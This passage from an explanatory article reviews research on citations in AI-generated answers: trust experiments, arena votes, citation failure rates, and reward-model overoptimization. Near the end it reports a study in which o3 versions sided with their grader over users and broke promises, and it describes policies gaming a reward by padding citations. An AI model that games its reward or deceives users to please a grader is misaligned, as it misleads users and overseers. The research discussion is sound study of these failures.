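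A randomized experiment gives more direct evidence of cause. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw random citations, taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. However, the citations appeared as numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the link's address. They did so for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (about 10%), so they had no direct way of knowing whether the citations in the rest were random.

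### Why researchers vote differently

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found a different pattern among scientists. They analyzed 12,249 votes from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, and 169 ResearchQA comparisons by PhD-level annotators. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation.

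| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatches with the reference list | – | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

Diversity here is the entropy of the citations, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of citations that go to source $i$. Four citations score 2 if each goes to a different paper and 0 if they all go to the same one. Eight citations spread evenly over four papers also score 2. So the researchers' preference for diverse but fewer citations is roughly a preference for citing each source once instead of repeatedly.

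This partly resolves the conflict with Search Arena, which counted cited sources. Citing a new source usually increases both the diversity and the number of citations, and these have opposite effects in the analysis by Hou and colleagues. The penalty therefore falls mostly on citing the same sources repeatedly.

The two arenas also differ in how models get their sources. In Search Arena, each model runs its own search, so a longer list of sources may mean it searched more thoroughly. One model won 63.9% of its contests when it could read many search results and 57.6% when it could read fewer. SciArena gives both models the same 30 passages and strips out most formatting, so a longer list of citations is a much weaker sign of thoroughness. In Zhao and colleagues' own analysis of SciArena votes, the coefficient for the number of citations was only 0.039, and voters preferred citations that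 matched the claims they were attached to.

Expertise probably matters too, because a researcher may recognize that a paper has nothing to do with the sentence citing it. But a scientific setting isn't enough to produce this pattern. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that on ScienceArena, a separate platform, answers to literature-review requests consistently did better with more citations, even when they discussed each reference only briefly. None of these studies varied the voters, the questions and the search separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

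Readers can spot the mismatches that are strongly penalized in ResearchQA, such as a citation number with no entry in the reference list, without opening a source. This fits the idea that voters mostly judge what they can see on the page.

Judge models don't solve this problem. Hou and colleagues tested four without giving them the sources, and none penalized mismatches as clearly as the researchers did. The judges did react to damaged reference lists, but changing the publication years to wrong past years lowered their preference for an answer more than changing them to future years, even though future years are obviously impossible.

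### Real sources that mislead

Votes that overlook poor support can do harm because poor support is common, as Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Verified Misguidance*. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange question-and-answer communities, on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and collected 112,000 answers from ten search-augmented models. After downloading the cited pages, they were able to evaluate 761,495 citations.

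| Type of failure | Example | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: the answer distorts its source | The cited page doesn't contain the claim | 30.6% |
| Suitability: the type of source isn't credible enough for the subject | A personal blog for a medical question | 27.1% |
| Alignment: the source's purpose conflicts with the question | A promotional page for a factual question | 5.1% |

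The reported overlaps imply that about 53% of citations fail in at least one of these ways. Since an answer usually has several citations, the share of answers with at least one failure is higher, from 71.3% for the best model to 96.1% for the worst.

All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but the quality of their citations differed. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs, with fidelity failures in 80–100% of their citations.

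Models that did well on fidelity often did badly on suitability. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time and misrepresented its sources 12.3% of the time. Differences between providers accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability, which suggests that the search system matters more for suitability than the model that writes the answer. Perplexity's reasoning model had about half the fidelity failures of its ordinary model (18.0% against 34.1%), but its suitability was nearly the same.

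Rewards for citation recall and precision measure only whether the cited sources support the answer, so they wouldn't penalize a model for accurately citing a supplement seller. To get the model to use more suitable sources, a designer would have to score the sources themselves, and the model would need enough control over the search to find better ones.

The failure rates depend on some debatable choices. A fixed table determines which types of source suit which subjects, so a careful blog by a doctor can fail on a medical question. The researchers could download only 58.3% of the cited addresses. If the program captured only part of a page, a faithful citation could look fabricated, which may partly explain why most citations were rated either fully supported or fully fabricated. Seo and colleagues argue that the true failure rates are higher because the sites that blocked their downloads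 were mostly forums. That argument is convincing for suitability but less so for fidelity.

### Where readers want citations

Too many citations can make an answer tiring to read, so a designer might want to reward them only where readers want them. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, had 402 people compare pairs of Wikipedia sentences and choose which one needed a citation more. People chose medical sentences over those from each of the seven other categories between 57% and 76% of the time.

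Eleven language models made the same choices as people only 50–63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked as needing a citation more often than people did, by up to 27%. They chose sentences with numbers up to 23% less often than people did, and sentences with personal names up to 20% less often.

Ando and Harada then trained five of the models with DPO on about 1,200 of these pairs. Agreement with people rose by an average of 5.8% relative to each model's starting level. The smallest model gained the most, going from 50% to about 56%, while Llama 70B fell by about one point. Only one person judged each pair, so some of the remaining disagreement may be noise that no training could remove. The experiment also didn't test whether citations in the preferred places help people catch mistakes.

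### Why more optimization can widen a gap

A reward model fitted to votes like those in Search Arena would probably reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Pages on roughly the right subject are easier to find than pages that support a particular claim, so the reward would do little to train the policy to find support. This flaw may do limited harm in the original votes, because many of the answers with more citations did come from a better search. Training against the reward can break that correlation, since the policy can learn to add citations without searching any better.

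*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this kind of failure develops. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained proxy reward models, most of them much smaller, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell.

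With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The first is for sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and the second is for reinforcement learning. Here α sets the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up with it (this β is not the KL penalty's weight). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula gives:

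| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Selection accounts for part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random error, and the gold score and the error are normally distributed with the same spread, then choosing answers with high proxy scores raises the gold score on average by only half as much as the proxy score. Such errors slow the gold score's rise but do not make it fall. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as the proxy overrating a kind of answer that was rare in its training data. Answers with thirty loosely related citations could be an example.

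More comparisons and larger proxy models improved the results. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found overoptimization in DPO and similar methods, which train directly on preference pairs.

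Collecting more votes helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. If the votes are the limiting factor, collecting a hundred times as many as Search Arena did would raise the achievable gain by only about 22%.

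In both studies the gold model stands for people's preferences, so the curves show a proxy diverging from those preferences. If people prefer the worse answer, the gold standard is itself wrong. Collecting more votes from readers who don't open the sources would mainly produce a model that better predicts how those readers vote.

Training can also make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used invented documents to change what versions of OpenAI's o3 believed about their grader. Later versions from a training run without safety training sided with the grader over users or developers more often than earlier ones did. In one test, a late version broke a promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% when it believed the grader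 rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

### What readers do with an answer

Some researchers record behavior instead of asking for ratings. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) studied real browsing and found that when a results page had one of Google's AI-written overviews, people clicked a cited source on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without an overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system tested, but they were still mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

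Low click rates could mean that people trust the answers too readily, or that the answers gave them what they needed. People's satisfaction with inaccurate references suggests too much trust, but click rates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Return visits and clicks can provide feedback from users who never rate an answer. Users of Asta, a research assistant for scientists, gave a thumbs up or down on fewer than 2% of its reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). The return rate was 62.3% for reports that a judge model considered high quality and 54.7% for those it considered low quality. Link click rates were 5.5% and 3.8%, respectively. These signals might be useful to add to a reward, but a policy could exploit them too, for instance by leaving out details so that readers have to click.

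The most relevant evidence comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), which randomly assigned people to research products with either an ordinary search engine or a tool based on a language model. The language-model group finished faster and was more satisfied with the experience. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool was right, but they relied too much on it when it was wrong. In a second experiment, color-coded highlighting of doubtful passages helped people spot errors and decide more accurately, while most other measures stayed the same. A reward based on satisfaction might therefore give such highlighting little or no credit.

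Time saved is an ambiguous measure of usefulness by itself. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people spent longer on a task when the answer came with reference links. The extra time was worthwhile if they used it to check a doubtful claim.

A better test would measure time, checking and decisions together, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) did. Participants answered two-choice factual questions after reading an AI system's response, which was right half the time and came with or without sources and an explanation. The researchers recorded whether participants relied on the response, clicked the sources and answered correctly, and how long they took.

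Researchers could use the same design to compare rewards. Each group of readers would get answers from a model trained with a different reward, and the researchers would count correct decisions separately for right and wrong answers. For the fish oil question, they would count how many readers know to avoid cod liver oil. Experiments on rewards have mostly measured only scores and ratings. Qiu and colleagues came closer when they had another model use each plain-language medical answer to answer a multiple-choice question, but that model read the whole answer, which a person in a hurry may not do.
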